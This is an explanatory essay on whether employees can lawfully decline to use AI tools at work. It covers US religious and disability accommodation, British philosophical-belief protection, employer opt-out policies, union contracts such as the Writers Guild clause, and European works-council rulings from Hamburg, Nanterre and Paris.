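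Maus's success encouraged David Durman, the Humanist administrator at the University of Kentucky, whose work includes editing grant applications. Humanism is a non-theistic philosophy centred on human well-being and moral responsibility. Durman believes he develops as a moral person by thinking through his work and his dealings with others. Palmer (2026) reports in *U of Kentucky Says Humanist Admin Exempt From AI* that Durman said handing over that labour "is undercutting my ability to be a moral actor". According to Mehta (2026) in *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work*, he also blamed AI for taking people's livelihoods, damaging the environment and stealing from human artists.

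Durman approached the American Humanist Association in late August, and one of its lawyers helped him apply. The university met with them in mid-September and approved the request on September 25. The exemption is narrow. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) explains that Durman need not personally use AI to do his work, but he may still have to attend meetings that involve it, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it. The university also says it may review accommodations as technology and jobs change.

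Reports disagree about whether Kentucky was already asking staff to use AI. Palmer writes that it had begun asking them to build AI into their work, and refers to a "requirement". Osmonbekov reports that the university had no AI directive, and Mollman reports that Durman was not required to use AI. Durman himself says he applied early in case a requirement came, which supports their accounts. The university was certainly promoting AI, and by June its training hub had connected more than 2,000 employees with AI courses and other learning opportunities. But Durman was probably encouraged and not yet required to use AI, so the university gave up very little by exempting him.

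### How Title VII works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers with at least 15 employees. To bring a claim for religious accommodation, a worker has to show several things, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI and the law, takes from earlier court decisions. Applied to AI, they are:

1. She has a religious belief, and holds it sincerely.
2. The belief conflicts with a job requirement to use AI.
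3. She told her employer about the conflict.
4. Her employer punished or threatened her for not meeting the requirement.

If she proves all four, the employer can still win by showing that it offered her a reasonable accommodation or that any accommodation would have caused undue hardship.

A religious belief need not involve God. During the Vietnam War, the US Supreme Court let men avoid the draft as conscientious objectors if their moral opposition to war held the same place in their lives as faith does for a believer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, took its definition of religion from those cases. The definition covers moral or ethical beliefs that a person holds as strongly as traditional religious views. Political opinions and personal preferences do not count by themselves, but a belief may be both political and religious.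 Sargeant and VanFleteren cite *Passarella v. Aspirus*, a COVID vaccination case in which a federal appeals court ruled that an objector may give secular reasons alongside religious ones.

The University of Kentucky had already won a case over a religious objection. Laurie DeVore, an employee, objected to its rule that staff get a COVID vaccine or take regular tests, and proposed that she work remotely or the university hire someone else to help. In *DeVore v. University of Kentucky Board of Trustees* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky held that her objection was not religious and that accommodating it would have been an undue hardship anyway. Durman asked for a much smaller accommodation and could point to three decades of Humanism.

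Sincerity is usually easy to establish. The EEOC tells employers to assume it unless they have an objective reason for doubt. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), in *Flashpoints In Focus*, give the example of an employee who complains that AI is hard to learn, is told she must use it anyway, and only then mentions her religion. They also suggest that an employer might ask why an employee used AI to write her request for an exemption from it. That would be a fair question, but she might object only to using AI in her job.

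Durman's claim would have been weakest on the second point. If the university did not require him to use AI, a court might have found no conflict. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* (2026) notes that nobody knows how courts will treat jobs in which AI is encouraged but not required. A worker whose performance rating depends partly on AI use would have a better case than Durman, especially if she could show that refusing to use AI had lowered her rating.

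### What counts as undue hardship

Until 2023, many courts let employers refuse a religious accommodation if it would impose more than a minimal burden. That year the Supreme Court decided *Groff v. DeJoy*, the case of a Christian mail carrier who had asked not to work on Sundays. A notice on the EEOC's *Compliance Manual on Religious Discrimination* (2021) explains that an employer now has to show that the burden would be substantial in the context of its whole business, given the business's nature, size and operating costs. FordHarrison adds that paperwork and irritated colleagues are not usually enough. Effects on colleagues matter only if they affect the business, for example by delaying work or making it less safe.

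A worker who uses AI for only a small part of her job should therefore have a good chance of getting an exemption. Solowey and colleagues think a company could probably let a marketing representative write her own materials while others in her department generate theirs with AI. It would be much harder to keep her away from everything her colleagues had made with AI, particularly if her job included republishing it.

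They also warn employers to check whether other staff are ignoring the tool without penalty. An employer that tolerates this will struggle to argue that it cannot accommodate a religious objector. Three months into MedTech's mandate, two in five employees had never used the assistant. An American company with similar figures would have trouble persuading a court that one more non-user would be a substantial burden.

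Maus's and Durman's employers agreed voluntarily, so no court had to apply this test and their cases set no precedent. In June 2026, FordHarrison knew of no appeals court that had ruled directly on a request to avoid AI at work. Two successful requests also don't show how often employers agree, because workers who are refused may give in, and the public would never hear of them. BambooHR's *Navigating Religious AI Exemptions in the Workplace* describes human-resources leaders as largely sceptical of such requests, although most employees would tolerate a colleague's exemption.

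Lawyers have to rely on disputes over other technology. In 2015 a jury found against a coal company that had refused to excuse Beverly Butcher, an evangelical Christian, from clocking in with a hand scanner. He believed the scanner would leave him with the "mark of the beast", a sign of the Antichrist in the Book of Revelation. The court awarded him $586,860. According to the National Law Review, the company had already let employees with hand injuries use a keypad, so it could hardly claim that letting Butcher use one was too burdensome. An employer that had excused a disabled worker from using an AI tool could have the same difficulty justifying its refusal to excuse a religious objector.

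The federal government may be willing to bring more such cases. The EEOC's enforcement plan of June 4, 2026, lists religious accommodation among the chair's priorities, but only in general terms, so it does not show what the agency thinks about AI. Gil notes another recent case, in which a hospital company agreed to pay $150,000 to settle the EEOC's claim that it had wrongly refused a remote employee a religious exemption from its vaccine rule.

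### A worker who supervises AI agents

Suppose an engineer's whole job is to supervise coding agents by giving them tasks, watching for mistakes and approving the results. She then comes to believe, sincerely and for religious reasons, that she must not use AI. Title VII protects a recent convert as much as a lifelong believer, so the question is what her employer could do to accommodate her.

The company could let the engineer write the code herself. Solowey and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to let a paralegal summarise company filings without AI if that takes four times as long. If the engineer's work also took four times as long without AI, she would produce a quarter as much, and the company might have to hire a second engineer who uses AI to make up the rest. If that cost $150,000 a year, a court would probably consider the cost substantial for a small company, but perhaps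 not for a very large one.

The employer could instead let the engineer review the agents' code while someone else instructs the agents. This might satisfy an engineer who objects to giving up her own judgement, because she would still use it to review the code. Someone like Durman, who says he cannot in good conscience take part in AI's spread, would still object.

A third option is to move her to another job. The EEOC's *Job Duty/Transfer Accommodation* (2021) covers changes of duties and transfers, and a large company might have a vacancy for an engineer who maintains old systems by hand or deals with customers. If no suitable job exists, the employer need not create one and could lawfully dismiss her. A start-up with eight employees would not have to consider any of this under Title VII, which does not cover employers that small.

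The engineer's position seems harsher if her employer hired her to write code and later changed the job. Sargeant and VanFleteren point out that if people did the job successfully before AI existed, employees may argue that AI is merely convenient. But the law considers the burden an exemption places on the employer now, and that burden grows as AI improves. Maus's request was probably easier to grant in May 2026 than it would be in 2028. Michael Steinberg, a lawyer who advises employers, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) that an accommodation may be reasonable today and unreasonable for the same employer in a year.

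Title VII therefore protects objectors least where AI is most useful. That is a reasonable way to limit costs, but it gives long-serving staff little security. Employers can also influence the outcome by rewriting job descriptions to make using AI an essential duty, as Sargeant and VanFleteren advise. They add that a company should have evidence that the duty is essential, such as measured differences in productivity. Without such evidence, a new job description would be a poor reason to refuse an exemption.

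### The pope's encyclical

On May 25, 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) about AI and human dignity. It compares the pursuit of AI to the building of the Tower of Babel and warns against reducing people to data and performance. Gil quotes its statement that "a slower pace in adopting AI does not mean opposing progress".

The encyclical explains neither of the two exemptions, though some reports have linked it to them. Maus's employer had agreed to the exemption before the encyclical came out. Durman told Osmonbekov that he had read parts of it but that Maus had influenced him more.

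The encyclical may matter more to later requests. Catholics don't need the pope's support to bring a claim, because Title VII protects a sincere belief even if nobody else in the same church shares it. But if an employer dismisses worries about dignity and jobs as politics, a Catholic worker can now answer that her church teaches them as theology. Jonathan Segal, an employment lawyer quoted by Gil, thinks some employees will inevitably use the encyclical in this way. Other faiths have similar arguments. For example, *A Jewish Case for AI work exemptions* (Ruttenberg, 2026) makes one from Judaism.

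The encyclical accepts that AI has benefits and does not tell Catholics to avoid it. It mainly demands that AI remain subordinate to human judgement and conscience. Mollman reports that Michael Naughton, who directs a centre for Catholic studies, thinks anyone who reads it as permission to refuse AI at work is "probably going down the wrong alley". A Catholic nurse who agreed with the pope might not object to a tool that suggests diagnoses if she could overrule it. The right accommodation for her would be the authority and time to disagree with the tool, which would also help her patients.

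### The same objection without a religion

A secular environmentalist who works with Maus and has organised her life around using less energy might also refuse AI because of the electricity it consumes. Their employer has to consider Maus's refusal because she can connect it to her faith, but it can order her colleague to use AI, even though the colleague may feel just as strongly and have better evidence. If the colleague's convictions are deep and comprehensive enough, she could argue that they amount to a religion, but many secular people would find that claim false or insulting.

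The usual defence of this difference is that religious people have long suffered persecution, and that forcing someone to disobey God is an especially serious wrong. The philosopher Brian Leiter replies that nothing about religion justifies favouring it over other claims of conscience. Jocelyn Maclure and Charles Taylor would protect any commitment that gives a person's life meaning and moral direction, religious or not. Their view fits Durman's case well, because the university accepted his moral convictions as sufficient without requiring him to believe in God.

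Still, Durman had advantages that another non-believer might lack. His convictions had a name and a published manifesto, and an organisation with lawyers supported him. Someone with the same views who had never heard of Humanism might describe them as "just how I feel", which sounds like a preference.

Title VII offers even less protection for a professional objection. A doctor who thinks her hospital's note-taking software makes dangerous mistakes is relying on evidence, not faith. Her objection may be the most useful one an employer receives, since it could prevent an injury. Other laws may protect her if she reports the danger, and Stinson's *AI and the Workplace* notes that federal labour law can protect employees who jointly raise concerns about AI. But the right to complain about the software does not give her the right to stop using it.

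### Philosophical belief in Britain

British law protects some secular convictions openly. Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at Grainger, a property company, and claimed that it had dismissed him because of his belief in a moral duty to act against climate change. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the law could protect such a belief, provided that:

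- he genuinely held it;
- it was a belief, and not an opinion based on the information currently available;
- it concerned a weighty and substantial aspect of human life;
- it was reasonably serious, coherent and important;
- it was worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

A worker who believes that people must make their own moral decisions might well meet these conditions. The second condition would exclude someone who objects because chatbots make too many mistakes, since better chatbots ought to change her mind. Concern about AI's use of electricity would probably qualify as part of a wider belief about humanity's duty to the planet, as Nicholson's belief did, but not as a view about the current efficiency of data centres.

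British employers have no general duty to accommodate a belief, even one that qualifies for protection, so a worker whose employer orders everyone to use AI would normally have to claim indirect discrimination. She would need to show that the order puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer could still defend the order as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as serving customers faster.

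The requirement of a shared disadvantage can defeat a claim by someone with an unusual belief. The claimant in *Gray v Mulberry* was a market support assistant at a fashion company who wrote and made films outside her job. She refused to sign a copyright agreement because, she said, she believed in people's right to own their creative work. The appeal tribunal held that she could not show indirect discrimination when nobody else was known to hold her belief. Maus might have had less trouble, since she could look for other Unitarians who objected to AI. British law therefore recognises more kinds of objection than US law does, but it may give less protection to the objectors it recognises.

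### Disability

Disabled workers usually have a stronger right to an individual exception than religious objectors do. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations unless doing so would cause significant difficulty or expense, and British employers must make reasonable adjustments. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Working with the Machine* (2026) notes that accommodations can include assistive technology.

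A disabled worker may need to use AI less than her employer requires or more than it allows. If a blind employee's screen reader doesn't work with the company's chatbot, her employer could fix the incompatibility, give her another tool or stop tracking how many queries she makes. A colleague with dyslexia might need AI to write reports in an office that bans it. In both cases the employer asks what the person needs to do her job. It may ask for medical evidence, which is usually easier to judge than evidence of a belief.

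Disability law doesn't help someone merely because she dislikes AI. It also doesn't normally require an employer to remove an essential duty, so the engineer who supervises AI agents would face much the same limit if a disability prevented her from supervising them.

| Route | Who qualifies | When an employer may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, United States | Someone with a sincere religious belief, or a moral belief of similar depth | When the exception would add substantial costs |
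| Disability, United States | Someone with a condition that substantially limits a major life activity | When the change would cause significant difficulty or expense, or remove an essential duty |
| Philosophical belief, Britain | Someone whose belief meets the *Grainger* conditions | When the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
| General opt-out | Anyone the mandate covers | When the policy excludes that job or task |

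### The case for a general opt-out

An employer could avoid most of these distinctions by letting anyone decline AI without giving a protected reason. The environmentalist would then have the same choice as Maus. Managers would not have to decide whether Humanism is a religion or question staff about their private beliefs, and employees would have no incentive to claim a religious belief they do not hold. The employer's usage figures would also be better evidence of consent, because employees who used AI would have been free to decline.

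Employers have three reasonable objections, and cost is the most important. Suppose that each member of a team of ten produces ten units of work a week with AI and eight without it. One religious exemption reduces the team's output from 100 to 98, but if five people opt out, it falls to 90. An employer that can easily exempt Maus may therefore not be able to exempt everyone who agrees with her.

Some of that cost would disappear if the employer judged everyone by results. Staff who worked more slowly without AI might earn smaller raises, as they could under Duolingo's present policy. Smaller raises would not be a punishment for refusing, as long as the employer measured the work fairly and did not raise its targets beyond what anyone could reach without AI. Objectors who care deeply will often accept a modest loss. But someone close to dismissal might be unable to refuse, even under a fair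 standard.

The second objection is that colleagues may have to do the AI work that an objector refuses. They could fairly complain if she kept the interesting tasks and left them to correct a chatbot's spreadsheets. A manager can ask her to take on other work of similar length and difficulty in exchange, as California already requires of pupils who decline dissection. If no fair exchange is possible, the employer has a good reason to refuse the exemption.

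The third objection is that some people would opt out without a sincere conviction, from habit or because they had never tried the tool. An employer could first ask them to attend a short demonstration, without making them use AI themselves. After that, if someone's work is good, it should matter little how deep her reasons for declining are. A test of sincerity also favours articulate people over those who struggle to explain a strong conviction.

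A general opt-out would not suit every job. An employer that advertises for someone to supervise AI agents can expect the person it hires to do so, and a hospital may need every nurse to respond to the same safety alerts. Elsewhere, a sensible policy would let existing staff decline to use AI themselves, hold them to the same standard of work, and review the arrangement once a year. Religious and disabled workers would still need their separate legal rights in jobs the opt-out excluded.

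No general American law requires private employers to offer such an opt-out, and an employer that offers one can usually withdraw it. Staff would have more security if the employer had to negotiate with them before changing it.

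## Union contracts and works councils that limit AI mandates

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Its 2023 agreement bars studios from making it "a condition of employment" for writers to use generative AI to produce scripts or similar work. Duolingo's management could change its AI policy whenever it liked, but studios cannot drop this clause until the agreement expires, and then they have to bargain with the guild.

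### What the writers' clause leaves open

A writer may still choose to use AI if the studio consents and she follows its policies, but she doesn't need permission to refuse it. John Rogers, a board member of the guild's western branch, said that "every writer I know loathes it", but that the guild wanted to leave room for future uses such as research, according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*.

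The clause covers only programs that generate writing, so a studio may still require a writer to use other software, such as a plagiarism checker. The studio may also assign her to rewrite an AI-written screenplay, but it must disclose where the screenplay came from and pay her as the first writer, not at the lower rate for a rewrite. This removes much of the financial reason to start with an AI draft. These terms protect a writer who worries about her pay and credit, but not one who objects to working on AI text at all.

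Informal pressure is harder to prevent. A studio that tells a writer to use ChatGPT or lose the job clearly breaks the agreement, but a producer might say only that he would love to see writers try it, or set a deadline that nobody could meet without it. Because writers move from project to project, a studio can also decline to rehire someone without giving a reason. The guild asks members to report any request to use AI on its rights page, which it updated in November 2026. Several reports about the same studio could reveal a pattern that no single writer would notice.

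The WGA's 2026 agreement left this clause unchanged. Its one new AI provision requires a studio to notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to an outside company to train a commercial AI system. The guild may then ask to meet about the licence, including any payment to writers, but cannot veto it. The A.V. Club article *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes the summary sent to members as "fairly light" on AI. The old protection was still worth keeping, because AI writes much better than it did in 2023 and studios have more reason to want writers to use it. But the agreement runs until May 2030, so wording from 2023 will have to cover whatever tools exist by then.

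The actors' and directors' unions also reached new agreements in 2026. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) describes consent rules for digital copies of actors and stronger creative authority for directors over AI-generated footage. Those terms govern what a studio itself does with AI, unlike the writers' clause, which gives writers a direct right to decline to use it. Such a right seems rare in other professions. National Nurses United and the American Association of University Professors are still calling for something like it, which suggests that most nurses and professors don't have it.

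### Why European regulators doubt a worker's consent

Under European data-protection law, individual workers can rarely give valid consent. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains that consent is invalid if people feel compelled to give it or will suffer for refusing. Employees depend on their employers, so they are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing the consequences. The board therefore accepts their consent only in exceptional cases, when refusing has "no adverse consequences at all".

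In the board's example, an employer asks employees for consent before a crew films in their part of the office, and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere. An employer could introduce an AI assistant the same way if employees who declined it kept equally good tools and suffered no disadvantage in their reviews. MedTech's assistant would fail this test because employees who did not use it risked a fine.

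These rules cover personal data rather than AI use itself, but the two usually go together at work because a company's AI assistant can record who asked what and when. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. The Article 29 Working Party, the board's predecessor, notes in its *Opinion on data processing at work* that an employer can sometimes rely on the employment contract or its own legitimate interests instead, if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The employer then doesn't have to ask each worker for consent, so a signed consent form counts for little, and refusing to sign one may not stop the processing.

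She also has little power to refuse the tool itself. Hogan Lovells' *Arbeitsrechtliche Aspekte beim Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* explains that German employers can in principle order staff to use AI even if they are critical of it. German law thus largely accepts the employer's argument from the contract.

Many European countries instead give much of the power to object to a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them within a company. If one worker refuses, her manager can pass her over for promotion. A council speaks for everyone, and the law gives its members special protection against dismissal. How much it can do depends on which of three rights it has:

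| Right | What the employer must do | If the council still objects |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell the council about its plans | The employer may go ahead |
| Consultation | Explain its plans and consider the council's opinion | The employer may go ahead afterwards |
| Co-determination | Reach an agreement with the council | The employer must wait for an agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board |

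### The Hamburg ruling on private accounts

In January 2024, the labour court in Hamburg decided one of the first cases about these rights and generative AI. The employer, a global medical-technology manufacturer according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), published guidelines that let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools at work if they wished, through a web browser and with private accounts they paid for themselves. The works council for the group of companies asked the court to make the employer block ChatGPT, arguing that the council had a right of co-determination.

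The court rejected all three of the council's grounds, as Schulke and Papke explain in *Germany*. German works councils have a right of co-determination over rules on employees' conduct, but the court held that the guidelines concerned only how people did their work. Councils have the same right over technology that can monitor staff, but the employer could not see into private accounts. Browser records might reveal that someone had used ChatGPT, but the company and the council already had an agreement about browsers. The third ground was health and safety, and the court found no concrete danger.

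The council still had rights to be informed and consulted, which German law expressly extends to AI. But the court held that a breach of those rights would not justify an order blocking the tool.

The ruling helps employers that merely allow AI more than those that want to require it. Schulke and Papke, whose firm says it obtained the decision, warn that company accounts would be assessed differently. An employer that sets a usage target has to measure use, which it can hardly do with accounts it cannot see.

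If a German company wanted each employee to send an AI assistant 200 queries a month, as MedTech did, its works council would almost certainly have co-determination over the monitoring, because the system would record each person's use. The council might agree to monthly totals for each branch but refuse to let managers see individual counts. The company could still tell people to use the assistant, since on the Hamburg court's reasoning that is an instruction about how to work. But it would have to enforce the instruction without individual usage logs, so it could not fine someone for sending only 179 queries.

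This protection helps an employee who objects to data collection, but it does much less for one who does not want to let AI replace her judgement, because a manager can still notice in a meeting that she drafted her report without it.

### The Nanterre ruling and the later French cases

In France, the equivalent body is the *comité social et économique* (CSE), which employers must consult about new technology. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, by the law firm CMS, describes a dispute that began in January 2024, when a company told its CSE that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The CSE repeatedly asked for a formal consultation. The company replied that it only had to provide information, and did not begin a consultation until September, three months after the CSE sued.

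The company had already started using some of the tools but argued that this was only an experimental "pilot phase." On February 14, 2025, the court in Nanterre, near Paris, rejected this argument because the pilot went beyond what the company needed to present a finished plan. The court treated the pilot as a first use of the tools and suspended them until the consultation was over. According to another law firm, Ogletree, the company also had to pay a fine.

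French works councils have a weaker right than German councils with co-determination, although Nanterre's suspension looks like a greater victory for workers than Hamburg's refusal. A French employer must consult the CSE but doesn't have to follow its opinion. By default, the CSE has one month to give that opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and the employer may then introduce the tools even if the CSE objects. A German council with co-determination can hold out for changes. The French council's advantage is that a court may stop the tools if the employer skips the consultation, which the Hamburg court would not do.

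French courts have since disagreed about which AI tools require consultation. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* reports that a court in Créteil suspended a press group's generative AI tools in July 2025. Two rulings from early 2026 are more relevant to mandates, because in both cases the employer said nobody had to use the software.

The first involved CS Group France, which wanted to replace the software where staff recorded their skills with two new programs. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026) recounts that the company's central works council asked for a consultation, an expert and a halt to the project. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* explains that the old software already used AI and did much the same things. The court still required a consultation because the company was extending the software to its whole staff and would use the data in important personnel decisions, including annual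 reviews.

Twelve days later, a court in Paris decided the opposite about Microsoft's assistant Copilot. The employer was offering it to volunteers in a four-month trial and had not decided whether to keep it. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the court found that the trial had little effect on working conditions and that the works council's fears about lost jobs and heavier workloads were hypothetical. The court added that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to workers' health.

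The two rulings are compatible, since a worker who ignores Copilot for four months probably loses nothing, while one who leaves her skills profile empty may have a poor annual review. The Nanterre court considered what the company would do with the results rather than relying on its assurance that use was voluntary. That is a better test of whether a tool is voluntary than the wording of a memo, and it would identify many of the mandates that take the form of a question in a performance review.

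CMS, which advises employers, considers the reasoning in some of these French decisions legally debatable. The decisions also come from lower courts, so higher courts may disagree. A further weakness of the Paris decision is that by the end of a four-month trial, a company may have paid for licences and reorganised work around the tool, making it harder for the works council to change anything. CMS accepts that a council could demand a consultation if an experiment dragged on.

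### The Politico arbitration

American employers have no works councils, so a union usually has to negotiate a say over new technology into its contract. The journalists' union at the news organisation Politico won a contract that required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would materially affect people's jobs. The contract also required a person to oversee any AI used for newsgathering.

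Politico published live AI-generated summaries of the Democratic convention in August 2024. The following year, it gave subscribers a tool that generated reports from its journalism. The union complained about both, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract.

The decision shows that AI terms can bind an employer. But it came more than a year after the convention, too late to give the journalists notice or put an editor in charge of the summaries. The Nanterre court, by contrast, could stop the tools while the consultation took place.

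The dispute was about what Politico published, not about an order that reporters use AI. Had there been such an order, the notice clause would have given the union two months to bargain for an opt-out, but would not have let any reporter decline. The screenwriters' clause would have protected a reporter who objected better.

### Whether a union can agree on a member's behalf

These contracts and rulings give workers a say, but mostly as a group. Suppose a publisher wants its 1,000 editors to start every report from an AI draft. Their union negotiates a 4% raise and a promise of no layoffs in return, and the members accept the deal by 700 votes to 300. Have the 300 who voted against it consented to using AI?

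The strongest argument for saying yes concerns access to information. A single editor might not know what the software stores or whether it made mistakes elsewhere, and she would look difficult if she kept asking. A union can demand answers and pay someone to study them. Under German law since 2021, a works council that has to assess AI is presumed to need an expert, and the employer pays for one.

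Bargaining power also makes the agreement more voluntary. The publisher can easily replace one editor who refuses, but not 1,000. If the union had voted no, the publisher would have had to improve its offer, drop the plan or risk a strike. Bargaining together gives the editors an alternative to quitting, which Elizabeth Anderson finds missing when employers say that unhappy workers can leave. Striking can be expensive, as the screenwriters found when they went without studio work for nearly five months.

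However, the 300 outvoted editors still have no acceptable way to refuse as individuals, even though they took part in a fair decision. In American workplaces, a union's contract also covers people in the bargaining unit who never joined. A doctor could not operate on a patient just because a patients' association had approved the operation by 70% to 30%. If the outvoted editors now use the AI drafts to keep their jobs, they are acquiescing, even though the rule has a much better claim to be fair than one the chief executive imposed alone.

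A defender of the union could reply that people live under majority decisions all the time. A voter who opposed a tax still has to pay it, and working life would be impossible if every employee could veto every rule. This is a good reply when one rule has to serve everyone. If the publisher stores all its reports in one system, it cannot run a different one for each editor, so it is sensible for a majority to choose the system. The same goes for what the software logs and how many reports the publisher expects each week.

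The reply is much weaker when each person could choose differently without affecting her colleagues. If an editor writes her own first draft to the same standard and deadline, the other 999 can still use AI, so the majority has little reason to decide for her. An editor with a religious objection keeps her separate legal right to an accommodation whatever the union has signed, but one who is worried about losing her skill has to rely on the union.

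Unions also have to choose between their members' interests. In 2026 the screenwriters' health fund was in trouble, and the WGA's 2026 summary calls it a key focus of the negotiations. The guild expects the deal to bring the fund at least $321 million. Members ratified the agreement 4,282 to 456. Nothing indicates that the guild gave up stronger AI terms to get the money, and some of the 456 may have voted no for reasons unrelated to AI. But a writer who cared most about AI had to accept or reject the whole package.

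The law sets some limits on what workers' representatives can give up. According to SKW Schwarz's *CJEU Ruling On Works Agreements* (2025), the European Union's highest court held that German agreements between employers and works councils must comply with general data-protection rules, and that judges may fully review whether they do. A council therefore cannot approve unlawful monitoring on its colleagues' behalf. American unions must represent everyone in the bargaining unit fairly, but the standard is loose, and a union may reasonably decide not to pursue one objector's complaint.

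The screenwriters' clause avoids most of the problem of outvoted minorities because the guild used its collective power to let each member refuse AI, rather than agreeing to it on their behalf. The actors' union did something similar by requiring a performer's own consent for certain uses of her digital copy. The publisher's editors could follow this approach by accepting AI drafts as normal practice, with a clause that lets any editor write her own. The publisher would probably want something in return, such as the right to hold editors who write their own drafts to the same deadlines.

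A more basic limitation of union contracts is that most people don't have one. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and most software engineers, who face some of the strongest pressure to use AI, do not. German employees have a works council only if they elect one, and fewer than half of private-sector employees have one. A screenwriter loses her protection when she takes a job that the guild's agreement doesn't cover, such as writing advertisements for an agency.

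Employers without a union could ask staff to elect a panel on AI. Both sides might then be better informed, and MedTech would have learned sooner that 200 queries were too many. But a panel that the employer can ignore or dissolve has no bargaining power. Legislators could instead give every employee the core of the screenwriters' clause, which is the right to refuse to use AI to generate her own work if she meets the same standard without it. Unions could then bargain over matters that require a single rule for everyone, such as monitoring and workload.
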